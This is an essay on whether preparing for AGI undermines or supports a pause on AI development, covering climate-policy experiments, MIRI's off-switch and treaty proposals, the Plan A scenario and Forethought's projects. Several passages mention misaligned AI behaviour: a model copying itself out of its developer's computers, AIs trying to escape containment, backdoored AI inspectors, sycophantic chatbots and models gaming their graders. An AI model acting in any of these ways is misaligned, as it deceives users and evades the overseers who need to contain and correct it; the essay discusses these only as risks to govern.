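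Her example is animal welfare, where she used to work. Radical activists break into factory farms at night, rescue some animals and film the conditions. Meat companies then become more willing to make welfare commitments to groups that offer them terms. One organisation can praise the meat producer Tyson for investing in an alternative to slaughter while another targets the same company on social media.

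Elmore thought almost nobody in AI safety was independent of the AI companies. She argued that the public finds it hard to believe a technology is dangerous when the people warning about it help to build it. She also thought that people who depend on a company for a salary or for access to its models come to see things its way. Her concern about salaries resembles Wei Dai's, and she has applied it to individuals. She called Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, a "sellout" after he announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, even though he thought the technology it was building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future.

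This criticism fits AI companies' safety teams better than it fits Forethought. She also argued that demanding a pause makes not building AGI the default, so that companies have to prove their product is safe. That argument applies more directly to preparedness, because an agenda that describes life after AGI and never mentions stopping treats building it as the default.

Elmore's examples mostly show radicals helping moderates, and don't show moderates making a radical demand easier to win. So protests for a pause might help Forethought get the laws it wants on digital minds, while Forethought does little to help the protesters.

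### Does demanding a ban make people give up?

MacAskill worries that campaigns for a stop weaken other work on AI risk by distracting people from easier measures. The demand for a decades-long worldwide ban could also lead people to accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so heavily that a human coup becomes more likely. Others may conclude that such a ban will never happen and that working on the problem is pointless. MacAskill thought gloomy messages about climate change had already discouraged people in this way.

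He added that this didn't justify misleading people about one's views, and that he was unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares were doing more good than harm. His worry depends on listeners believing both that only a ban will help and that a ban is impossible. Campaigners can prevent the second belief by describing how a ban could happen, as ControlAI does by giving each lawmaker a specific next step.

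A climate experiment offers some evidence about the effects of gloomy messages. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But none of the 11 made people put more effort into a task that funded tree planting, and several reduced it. Alarming messages may therefore spread well without getting people to do much about the problem. The experiment did not test how people respond when told that the only solution is one they consider impossible.

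### Experiments on climate policy

Climate researchers have also tested whether a modest remedy reduces support for a stronger one. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein studied a policy that would put households on renewable electricity unless they opted out. Economists generally expect a carbon tax to do much more, but it has visible costs. In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, participants supported the tax less when the default was also on offer. Hagmann and his colleagues think the default gave people false hope of solving the problem without much sacrifice.

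They also found that the default no longer reduced support for the tax when they told participants how little it would achieve, and that people still liked the default. Such disclosure is close to what Wei Dai asked of the movement MacAskill proposed. If the result carries over to AI, preparedness advocates could protect support for a pause by saying plainly how much of their work will probably remain unfinished without one.

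Learning about adaptation does not seem to have the same effect. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove, Vandenbergh and colleagues (2015) tested whether talk of coping with a warmer world would make Americans less willing to prevent it. They did not find that it did. Adaptation is probably the closest climate equivalent of AGI preparedness, since it means getting ready for a change that others are trying to prevent.

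Studies have found mixed evidence on whether learning about geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) weakens support for cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave more than 650 people the chance to pay for reductions in carbon emissions. Those who had learned about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere paid for more reductions than those who had not, apparently because the idea frightened them. Campbell-Arvai, Hart, Raimi and colleagues (2017) surveyed 984 American adults about removing carbon dioxide from the air. Reading about some of the methods made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for cutting emissions.

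The difference may be whether the remedy is reassuring. The green default and carbon removal make the problem look manageable, while spraying particles into the stratosphere makes it look desperate. Forethought's list of grand challenges, which includes automated armies and insect-sized drones, will probably alarm most readers. Company scaling policies are more like the green default, because they cost little, are voluntary and are easy to mistake for a solution. If so, the 2023 critics had a stronger case than people who make the same complaint about preparedness research.

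People can also overestimate how much a backup plan weakens support for prevention. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary measures. The others kept contributing even when geoengineering was used. But the players who controlled it expected contributions to fall, so they often held back a tool that would have left everyone better off. Preparedness advocates could make the same mistake if they abandoned useful work only because they feared it would weaken campaigns to stop AGI.

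All of these studies apply to AGI only by analogy. Most participants had heard of climate change long before they took part, and many already had firm political views about it, while opinion on AGI is less settled. The experiments also measure immediate reactions to a short text or a game. They cannot show what happens over ten years to a profession whose members depend on having solutions, so they provide almost no evidence about Wei Dai's route.

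### Civil defence in the early 1980s

In 1982 the Reagan administration asked Congress for more than $4 billion over seven years for civil defence against nuclear attack. The plan was mainly to move people out of cities during a crisis. Officials presented the programme as insurance, much as Moorhouse and MacAskill present preparation for an intelligence explosion. Groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility replied that planning to survive a nuclear war made such a war seem acceptable and therefore more likely.

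The plans did not calm the public. Many towns and counties refused to take part, and Congress provided much less money than the administration wanted. The peace movement benefited when a Pentagon official remarked that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. In June 1982, as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand nuclear disarmament.

In this case, visible preparation probably strengthened the demand to prevent the disaster, because people found the plans absurd. Better plans might have been more reassuring. This is uncomfortable for advocates of AGI preparedness, since the most convincing work may also be the most likely to reduce pressure for a halt.

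### A test for AI

No published experiment seems to have measured whether learning about AGI preparedness changes support for a pause or halt. Researchers could easily adapt the carbon tax study to test this. They would ask one group about a halt alone, a second group after it read about a preparedness programme, and a third after it read about the same programme with a warning that it will probably not finish in time. If support for a halt were lower in the second group than in the first, but not in the third, preparedness advocates could fix the problem by adding the warning.

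The participants should include legislators' staff, who are more likely than the public to choose between a halt and a milder bill. Wei Dai's fear would take longer to test. Researchers could ask people entering the field how long they expect the problems to take to solve and whether they would support a pause, then ask them again every year. If he is right, they will become more confident and less willing to pause, even when outsiders see little progress.

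## How preparation can make a slowdown possible and useful

A president who decided tomorrow to halt AI development would not know where all the chips are, or how to check that China had stopped too. Working these things out beforehand is also preparation. Preparedness advocates can therefore answer their critics that preparing for AGI and stopping it support each other. Preparation could give governments the means to stop, help rivals reach a deal, bring more people into the campaign for a pause, keep a pause from concentrating power, and limit the damage if no pause comes. How well this answer works depends on what people prepare.

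### The off switch

MIRI's off switch would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI work worldwide, for decades if necessary. Barnett and Scher don't decide who that authority should be, though they mention the American government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states. They suggest giving the switch several levels, since a terrorist misusing a model and a model acting on its own call for different responses. A first version might cover only the United States.

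They expect a halt to have up to three stages. If an AI had copied itself out of its developer's computers, governments would first have to contain it. A pause of months or years would then give countries time to negotiate a longer moratorium. Governments could skip the first stage by pausing before any emergency.

Most of the off switch still has to be designed. Barnett and Scher's agenda lists about 400 research questions. Some are very basic, such as whether the president could legally order a halt tomorrow, which agency would pass the order on to a data centre, and whether there is another way to shut the centre down if the first fails. Governments need a clear chain of command because a late order could be useless and a false alarm could be expensive. The amendment that eleven British MPs backed would settle part of this for Britain by giving a minister the power to order a halt.

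A list of 400 questions about how to get ready is a preparedness agenda in the ordinary sense. Part of the disagreement between MIRI and Forethought is therefore about which preparation should come first.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes what governments could do with an off switch. The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its executive council. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Two open models from 2025 exceeded the upper limit, DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of about four and gpt-oss-120B by a factor of about five. People could keep using the models they already have.

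The coalition would have to find the chips to enforce the limit. Police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent outside monitored sites (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). At those sites, inspectors would check in person whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

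The draft also bans some research on algorithms, though it acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two and a half years one chip could do what 16 can do today, and the rule about unmonitored chips would soon be ineffective. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done banned research.

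Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and then, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. The restrictions would end when AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. World leaders could also require progress against unemployment, misuse and concentration of power before lifting them. In that case, people would have to work on these transition problems during the halt, and Forethought's research would help governments meet the conditions for ending it.

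Verification technology would take a year or two to get ready, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander. That is a good reason to start early, because a government that began only after deciding to pause would have to rely on human inspectors in the meantime. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate from Kokotajlo's team that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the price of each new data centre. MIRI's staged version of the agreement begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, which countries could adopt without agreeing that a halt is necessary.

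The draft may already be going out of date. It was written in 2025 and says countries need to stop before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development. Once such an AI has been trained, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive inspection. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had sped up the development of its successors.

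The chips that remain in monitored sites are another weakness, because a country that openly quit the agreement could start training on them at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might put such a country a decade or more away from superintelligence. MIRI's draft allows the chips because its team wanted people to be able to keep using today's AI and hoped strong enforcement would be enough.

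Governments could also build all this and never use it. Barnett and Scher think the hardest part is persuading decision makers to build the switch, which only campaigning can do.

### AI tools for verification and bargaining

Any inspection risks giving away secrets. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre might learn how Chinese companies train their models, and vice versa, so each government has a reason to refuse. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests using an AI model as a go-between, which could examine everything at a site and report only whether the inspected country was keeping the agreement. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss automated arms inspection of this kind in Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*.

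Other tools on the list could help before an agreement exists. One would search for compromises in negotiations that involve too many issues for diplomats to explore by hand. A second would gather public information about whether countries were complying with treaties, and a third would publish forecasts on important questions. Forethought also proposes tracking how often public figures turn out to be right, so that a legislator could look up what a chief executive predicted or promised two years earlier.

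Such tools would suit the cooperation Kokotajlo has in mind. He compares it to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted and spied on one another stayed in constant contact. He imagines hundreds of people on each side working out the details as they arise.

But the AI inspector has to be trustworthy too. If an American company built it, China would suspect a backdoor. The two countries could build it together and each test it, but that requires a lot of cooperation before they have a deal. A review of the AI Futures Project's plan, *Plan A by AI 2040*, argues that AI will not help much with enforcement when the deal has to start, although it should become far more useful later. The first agreement will therefore probably depend on people and simple hardware.

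People can also use these tools for bad purposes. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* warns that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and plotters prepare a coup. Forethought expects the benefits to be larger, partly because the rest of society could use the same tools to organise against such people. That is plausible if everyone has the tools, but less so if the plotters get them first.

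### A wider coalition for a pause

People who doubt that AI will ever take over may still want a pause. The draft agreement mentions unemployment, war and misuse as other reasons to support a halt. Someone who thinks AI systems may be able to suffer has a reason to wait until researchers understand more about consciousness. MIRI adds that a moratorium would give society time to adapt to new weapons and disruption of work.

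Concentration of power may be the best of these reasons for winning over politicians, because it threatens them personally and even those who consider talk of extinction far-fetched can object to it. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are useless in domestic politics, so a president can't use them to become dictator. Superintelligence would be extremely effective for that purpose. MIRI's draft estimates that on the present course, between one and ten people would control it.

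Preparedness research can make worries about AGI specific enough to act on. Researchers could tell a union which jobs are likely to disappear first, or tell a parliamentary committee how somebody might use an automated army in a coup. They would also have to say that a pause is one of the remedies, which they have mostly not done in their research agendas. PauseAI US, which has local groups in 25 states, could then offer worried people something to do.

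The members of such a coalition would not all want the same kind of pause. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036–37. A union that campaigned for a slowdown to save jobs would feel cheated by this, even if its members received generous payments. People who fear concentrated power may dislike chip tracking almost as much as superintelligence, because the state would do the tracking. A government could also buy off some members cheaply, for example with a retraining programme.

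The option to stop is therefore likely to attract the broadest coalition. People who disagree about when to turn off the chips can still agree that governments should know where they are.

### A pause that does not concentrate power

MacAskill worries that efforts to prevent takeover could centralise AI development and so make a human coup more likely. MIRI's team accept that there is some danger. Their agreement would let governments monitor training and keep track of researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave a company or a few officials with an aligned superintelligence under very little public oversight.

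Barnett and Scher also think it matters how a halt comes about. If the United States won the race and then imposed a halt on everyone else, it would have nearly unlimited power over other countries. If many countries built the switch together and all accepted the same rules, no single government could easily take it over. Even then, Barnett and Scher want research on how to keep control of the switch from unauthorized people, or from a misaligned AI that would use it to shut down its competitors. For reading on power grabs, they suggest work by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and his colleagues, so MIRI's preferred plan already draws on preparedness research.

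One problem in designing a pause is deciding who can stop AI development and who can restart it. Suppose any one of five national inspectorates could order a 30-day stop, but a longer stop or a restart needed the agreement of four. These rules would let a single inspectorate respond to an emergency while limiting the harm a corrupt one could do. If every decision needed four votes, a stop might come too late. Constitutional lawyers could work on such rules now, without knowing when a pause will come.

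MIRI's draft instead keeps the council small so that members can change the rules quickly, and MIRI expects other powerful states to join later. A small council makes agreement easier but leaves most of the world with little say over a technology that affects everyone. Countries left out might also have less reason to obey the rules.

Openness is another safeguard against tyranny. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models and which values they put into them, so that nobody can secretly build an army of AIs loyal to one person. He would also let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. But these measures can spread knowledge of how to build advanced AI, and a halt is harder to enforce when more people have that knowledge.

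### MacAskill's "kitchen sink" strategy

Preparation could also insure against governments never agreeing to a pause, which is a large part of MacAskill's case. In the comments on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described a view in which the risk of AI takeover is high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%. He thought the right response was "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a bit. He considered many of these measures easy, and he included ways to slow the intelligence explosion.

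MacAskill's optimism depended partly on how fast he expected AI to advance. His best guess was that once AI fully automated AI research, it would produce three to five years' worth of progress in a year. At that speed, people would have some time to learn from one generation of AI before the next arrived, though he gave a 10–20% chance to a much larger explosion. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares were the ones relying on a single plan, a global ban.

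A stop advocate answered that the easier measures "aren't in fact wins at all" if the aim is to keep everyone alive, because they would leave the risk of takeover far above a comfortable level such as 0.1%. MacAskill had asked how anyone could be so sure that all the work people might do, with AI's help and perhaps extra time, would be insufficient. The advocate asked in return why anyone should be confident that it would be enough.

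Suppose governments and companies adopt ten measures, and each removes a tenth of whatever risk is left. An optimist who estimated the risk at 10% would lower that to about 3.5%, and a pessimist who estimated it at 90% would lower that to about 31%. If the measures work like that, they are worth far more to the pessimist, because they cut the estimated risk by 59 percentage points instead of 6.5.

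The advocate presumably thinks the measures don't work like that. Suppose 80 of the 90 points come from a problem that researchers can solve only during a long halt. The ten measures then affect only the other 10 points, and the risk falls from 90% to 83.5%. The most important question is whether many modest efforts can together reduce the main danger, and it remains open because nobody has tried to align a superintelligence.

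Even 3.5% is far too high for anyone who wants 0.1%, and MacAskill doesn't claim it would be acceptable. But a measure can be worth taking even if the remaining risk is too high to make building superintelligence acceptable. If companies are going to build it anyway, cutting the risk by 6.5 points saves a great many lives in expectation. So the advocate's 0.1% standard, though a good argument against building superintelligence, is a weak one against insurance, unless the insurance reduces the chance of a pause by more than the break-even amount.

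Forethought's list includes, as a form of insurance, an organisation that would make deals with AI systems that might be misaligned but are still too weak to take over. Such a system could get something it wanted in return for admitting its aims and helping with alignment. If a system did admit to misaligned aims, campaigners would also have better evidence for a pause than any they have now.

### Plan A

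The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to combine preparation with a slowdown. Its recommendation, Plan A, takes the form of a story that runs from the present to 2040. The United States makes only good decisions in it, while other countries behave as the authors think they really would. The main steps are:

1. In 2029, with superintelligence about a year away, the American president offers China a deal that works even if each side expects the other to cheat.
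2. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit.
3. Companies go on training models in these data centres, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. They publish their research, and people around the world can use the models.
4. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Billions of copies work on alignment, inside data centres designed to hold them even if they want to escape.
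5. Around 2040, if people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy, and superintelligence comes later.

If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause continues. If the deal collapses, the two countries destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the race does not restart with ten or a hundred times the computing power.

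Transition problems take up much of the story. A citizens' dividend replaces lost wages, starting at $25,000 per person in 2033. Countries limit the fastest growth to special zones that everyone can inspect, because a country that grew much faster than its rival could soon overpower it. AI forecasters help voters see where each policy leads. A supplement covers how to divide up space.

These measures also help the slowdown last, which gives people time to finish preparing. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, *Plan A* rejects a complete shutdown as hard to get and unstable, and its deal is meant to keep benefiting people so that they continue to support it. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. *Plan A* also calculates that a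 secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade.

The plan is also fragile because it depends on AI advisers that don't yet exist. Once people have learned to trust them, these advisers are expected to generate most of the political will for the dividend and the growth limits.

### Criticism of Plan A

Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He expected people and AIs working on alignment together to reach wrong answers and continue anyway. But he thought the attempt might produce frightening evidence and persuade world leaders to switch to a full shutdown. If he is right, Plan A is useful mainly as a step towards the halt that MIRI wants.

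One critic, commenting on the plan's announcement, objected that it lets researchers share their discoveries. The critic thought somebody would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, making restrictions on big data centres useless, and wanted legal penalties for spreading such knowledge. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers, though he was open to tougher rules if the political will for them appeared. Unlike the critic, Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that with open research, "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

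Another reader raised a problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results from everyone else, both governments would learn of the efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. The deal would survive only if both feared misalignment enough not to cheat. Neither openness nor secrecy therefore protects the deal if such an algorithm exists, and the underlying disagreement is about how likely it is to exist. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent the discovery.

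The plan relies mainly on suppressing progress in algorithms, and lets the number of chips grow quickly. A Lightcone employee who worked on it for months would instead restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve, and thought that in many scenarios this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Restricting chips would also leave fewer new data centres to destroy if the deal broke down, which matters because few governments would destroy their most valuable property just as a race was starting. But it would probably also reduce growth and dividends, which are meant to keep people loyal to the deal.

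Many critics think America or China would never agree to the plan. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and his co-authors give it, or something like it, at most a one in five chance. They argue that China is behind and would gain from an agreement that kept the two countries level, which is reasonable but untested. Greenblatt thinks verification and openness would bring much of the plan's benefit even if governments carried out the rest badly. That matters more than the plan's exact dates, since no government will follow a scenario year by year.

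People can also start some of this preparation now. Kokotajlo wants engineers to build verification devices and kits that restrict existing chips to running models. He suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. He would also protect whistleblowers and track chips. Advocates of stopping could support nearly all of this.

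### Which Forethought projects would help a pause?

*Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists eight projects that Forethought would like people to set up. The authors chose them to make the transition to superintelligence go better, and none is a campaign to prevent it, but their effects on a pause would differ a lot. The sorting below is a judgement, since none of the projects has a track record.

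| Project | Effect on a pause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for coordination | Helps | Rivals could check each other without giving up secrets |
| Coalition of machine learning researchers | Helps | Its members could refuse to work past agreed red lines |
| Tests of AI for sabotage and backdoors | Helps | Governments need to trust the AI that inspects data centres |
| AI for better public reasoning | Probably helps | Voters could check companies' promises and forecasts |
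| Deals with misaligned AI | Neutral | A confession would support a pause, but deals make it easier to carry on |
| Space governance institute | Neutral | Most of its work concerns a later period |
| Evaluation of AI character | Could hinder | Good ratings could reassure legislators |
| Automated macrostrategy | Could hinder | It strengthens the case for leaving hard questions to AI |

The researchers' coalition could affect a pause most directly. Forethought proposes that members make individual pledges, which could help the group avoid antitrust problems, and then boycott developers that cross certain lines. These lines are meant to be minimal and uncontroversial, so the coalition would not demand a stop to all frontier work at first. But once it can organise a boycott, it could later use one to press for a pause.

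Forecasting tools could backfire. If a trusted system forecast a 3% chance of a treaty, that forecast could be partly self-fulfilling. The system's operators could reduce this risk by also publishing conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a treaty if the United States proposed one.

The space institute might matter more than the table suggests. Forethought mentions data centres in space as a near-term issue, and inspectors could hardly visit chips in orbit. An institute that got governments to include orbiting chips in any inspection regime would close a possible gap. Forethought is unsure, though, whether space governance is important yet.

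Character evaluations carry the same risk as the companies' scaling policies, since a developer could present a good score as proof that its model is safe. An evaluator could limit the harm by stating with every score that a model may behave well in tests and badly later. The evaluator could also support a pause by publishing bad results that a company would rather withhold.

Automated macrostrategy means making AI better at large strategic and philosophical questions. It could make a pause far more productive if the improved systems existed before the pause began. But it also gives developers an argument for continuing until AI is good enough to do this thinking. Better training data for strategic reasoning would also make frontier models more capable. Forethought estimates that useful training would take dozens of times as many human ratings of arguments as researchers have collected, so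 these effects are unlikely to be large soon.

Forethought was itself working on AI character and space governance, and was "very interested" in automating macrostrategy. None of these is among the four projects that seem most likely to help a pause. Forethought has published ideas for coordination tools, but under the list's plan other people would found the organisations that build them. Forethought could therefore do more for a pause, without dropping any of its work, by looking first for people to build the verification tools and start the researchers' coalition.

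## Stopping now or after AI can help with the problems

Plan A pauses AI development at about the level of the best human experts, because billions of such AIs could then work on alignment. Some preparedness advocates want a pause at a similar point so that AI can also help with the transition problems. In the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill wrote that he favoured slowing the intelligence explosion, in particular a "Pause at human-level". Wei Dai and Dickens want to stop as soon as possible. They all accept a pause and disagree mainly about when it should happen.

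One reader asked MacAskill why he had written about making AI go well if he favoured pausing, and why he was more hopeful about making it go well than about a pause.

### MacAskill's case for going faster first

In his 2025 reply to Bensinger, MacAskill leaned towards thinking that slightly faster AI development was good then, though he was unsure. He gave three reasons. If AI begins to speed up AI research sooner, the intelligence explosion starts earlier and stretches over a longer period. It also starts while the world has fewer chips, so progress that comes from software alone runs short of computing power sooner. And society takes notice of AI earlier, which leaves more time to invest in aligning the more powerful systems that come later.

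He illustrated the point about computing power with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of AI got its name. He thought the world would have been better off if researchers had left that conference with algorithms as efficient as the human mind. Progress would then have depended on building computers, which is slower than improving software and easier to control. He also thought it would have been good if AI had grown to a tenth of the world economy decades ago and stayed there. Better algorithms would then be the only source of progress, whereas today hardware is growing rapidly too.

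A stop advocate thought the Dartmouth scenario would probably have been a disaster. The intelligence explosion would have begun slowly but gathered speed, and nobody had yet thought about alignment. After a couple of decades, humanity might have lost so much influence to machines that it could not recover.

MacAskill's reasons also depend on how faster progress affects investment. Impressive models attract money for data centres, so speeding up AI may lead to more chips being made sooner and weaken the limit he was counting on. The argument about waking people up is weaker than it was in 2025, because by late 2026 senators, company heads and much of the public were already alarmed. The remaining benefit, a longer explosion, is worth having only if people use the extra time. MacAskill thought that how the explosion happens and who governs it matter far more than when it happens.

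### Why wait for AI's help?

The idea of timing a pause to get the most from AI goes back at least to the 2023 debate about pausing, which included a proposal called the "surgical pause". If the world can stop for only six months, it should choose the most useful six months. Alignment researchers learn more when they have advanced models to experiment on, so the best time is probably just before AI becomes dangerous.

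In April 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought applied similar reasoning to the transition problems. He thought a pause might be ten times as beneficial once AI could help significantly with them, and he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. If the factor of ten is right, waiting is better unless it cuts the chance of a pause by more than a factor of ten, or something irreversible happens in the meantime.

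Davidson usually thinks of the world as having "limited chips" to spend on a pause. He believed that pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful, and feared that people who saw an early pause fail would be less willing to try again. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, had given the same reasoning for not signing a letter that called for a six-month pause. He expected a pause to do much more good later, and thought a voluntary one might use up the opportunity. But he said he might feel differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

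A pause at human level could also help with alignment. In the discussion of *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, calebp pointed out that developers would have much stronger evidence that they could control human-level systems than superintelligence. Dickens had written that the plan does nothing about misalignment or misuse, because the human-level AI must already be sufficiently aligned, refuse unethical tasks and resist every attempt to trick it. Both can be right, because stopping at human level is safer than continuing to superintelligence but less safe than stopping before developers have built AI that could cause a catastrophe.

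### Wei Dai's case for pausing now

Wei Dai was surprised that MacAskill wanted to wait, since MacAskill expects humanity to waste most of the future's potential even if it survives. Many of the best opportunities to improve that future may come early in the transition, while companies are still deciding what kinds of AI to build. Few people are working on these opportunities, so some are permanently lost every month without a pause. For example, if companies settle on AIs that do whatever users want, it may be hard to introduce AIs that care about doing good and admit they are unsure what good is.

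He also asked why there could be only one pause. The first would create inspectors, rules and a precedent, and people could use the time to make the next AI systems better at philosophy and strategy. Those systems would make a second pause more productive. He thought later pauses would be much easier if the first lasted until people knew how to build aligned AIs competent in both subjects.

Davidson accepted that pausing now might make another pause more likely, but he doubted that anyone could build AIs good enough at philosophy and strategy with the abilities available in spring 2026. He also asked whether the same total delay would do more good as a slowdown, because developers could fix problems in one model before building the next. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether today's systems are good enough to learn from. If they are, people could do useful work during Wei Dai's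 first pause; otherwise, it would mainly give institutions more time.

Holly Elmore considers the discussion of timing academic. In an earlier forum exchange, she argued that campaigners who want a pause at any date have to start asking for it now, because nobody can reliably time a political demand for the last possible moment. She thought a pause would become more popular as people became familiar with the idea, so asking early would build political support rather than use it up.

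Both effects are plausible, since talking about a pause and actually pausing could affect support differently. Talking about a pause makes the idea familiar without burdening the public. An actual pause places a heavy burden on companies and their customers, so a disappointing one could damage support. Campaigning early is therefore safer than pausing early, and someone who agrees with Davidson about timing can still join the campaign.

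In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputes that stopping too much is a serious danger. She thinks the harm from regulating AI too heavily is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also sees little risk that humanity would stop and then fail to restart for an extremely long time, since nobody is likely to forget about a technology that valuable. This is a good answer to the fear of a permanent stop, but it doesn't address Davidson's worry that the world might stop too briefly and too soon.

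### Would anyone be able to stop at human level?

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, July 2026) gives reasons for doubt. It defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. Such AI would be enormously profitable, so companies would lobby much harder against stopping. It would also speed up AI research, probably more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do work that once took a team of experts, inspectors would have trouble finding secret projects.

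His third reason concerns a company that plans to build up a lead and use it to work on safety at the last minute. Stopping would certainly reduce its profit, and a rival may build the dangerous system anyway, whereas disaster is only a possibility if it continues. Dickens expects the company's leaders to persuade themselves that the risk is acceptable. Finally, human-level AI could change the economy and society so much that a plan made beforehand no longer fits. One reader added that a company might find pausing even harder after going public, presumably because it would have to answer to many more investors.

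Dickens also gives an argument for the other side. The public already dislikes AI and would dislike it much more if it took people's jobs, and that anger might create enough political will to overcome the money. He hopes it will, but thinks this is no reason to wait. Unemployment might come too late, because companies could use AI to automate their own research before they replace many workers elsewhere, and most voters would notice only the job losses.

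People might also fail to recognise the right moment to pause, because AI does not reach human level at everything at once and its developers know more about its abilities than governments do. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, separates the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to track how risky it is. A pause at human level needs both, while a pause now depends much less on the ability to track risk, because nobody has to identify a threshold before it starts.

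*Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026), published in February, proposes that governments use technical benchmarks to define a threshold in advance, and that a panel of experts confirm when AI has crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and hold an international convention on how to manage what follows. MacAskill wants the threshold to be low enough that governments can act before a catastrophe but high enough that advanced AI can assist the delegates.

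This would make the moment harder to miss, and it could begin without a treaty because only the United States has to pause. But a month is shorter than Anthropic's own delay in training a single model. AI might help draft an agreement, but it can't make parliaments trust one another, and delegates could hardly negotiate inspections of every large data centre in a month unless diplomats and engineers had done most of the work beforehand.

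Dickens concludes from this difficulty, in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, that the best thing to do today is to lay the groundwork for stopping, since anyone who plans to stop at human level has to succeed before an intelligence explosion begins. This makes the off switch at least as urgent for MacAskill and Davidson as for people who want to stop now. An immediate pause can begin with improvised inspections and improve them later, but a pause in the middle of rapid progress has to work almost at once.

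### Can AI do the philosophy?

Waiting for AI's help makes sense only if AI will be good at the problems people want to give it. Wei Dai has warned for several years that it may be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. Philosophy is hard to grade, and so is long-term strategy, because nobody can wait fifty years to see whether a plan worked.

Worse, he thinks AI could slow progress in these subjects by convincing people of bad ideas or flattering them about their own. He cites reports of sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, and of "AI psychosis", where conversations with a chatbot reinforce a person's delusions. Researchers who use one AI model to grade another already encounter a version of the problem, because the model being trained finds ways to get high scores from the grader.

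Dickens accepts that philosophy may not be the hardest subject for AI. His argument requires only that AI be worse at philosophy than at AI research, because then the intelligence explosion comes before the philosophical problems are solved. He also considers a version of the plan with no pause, in which people solve all the problems after AI makes them much more productive but before it controls the future. That would work only if the problems were much easier than they look.

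The best reply is still calebp's, that if humans can make progress on these problems, human-level AI can too. But how much AI would help depends on how much progress humans can make. If philosophers have achieved as little in 300 years as Dickens thinks, AIs that reason equally well and a hundred times as fast could achieve just as little in three years, so they would need to think better as well as faster.

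Davidson was more optimistic. He expected AI to speed up philosophy more than science and technology, because philosophy needs no experiments, but less than mathematics and coding. He granted that an AI that can't do philosophy properly won't speed it up at all, but he thought AI systems had been "pretty good" at it so far. Wei Dai worries that AI systems would seem good at philosophy even if they weren't.

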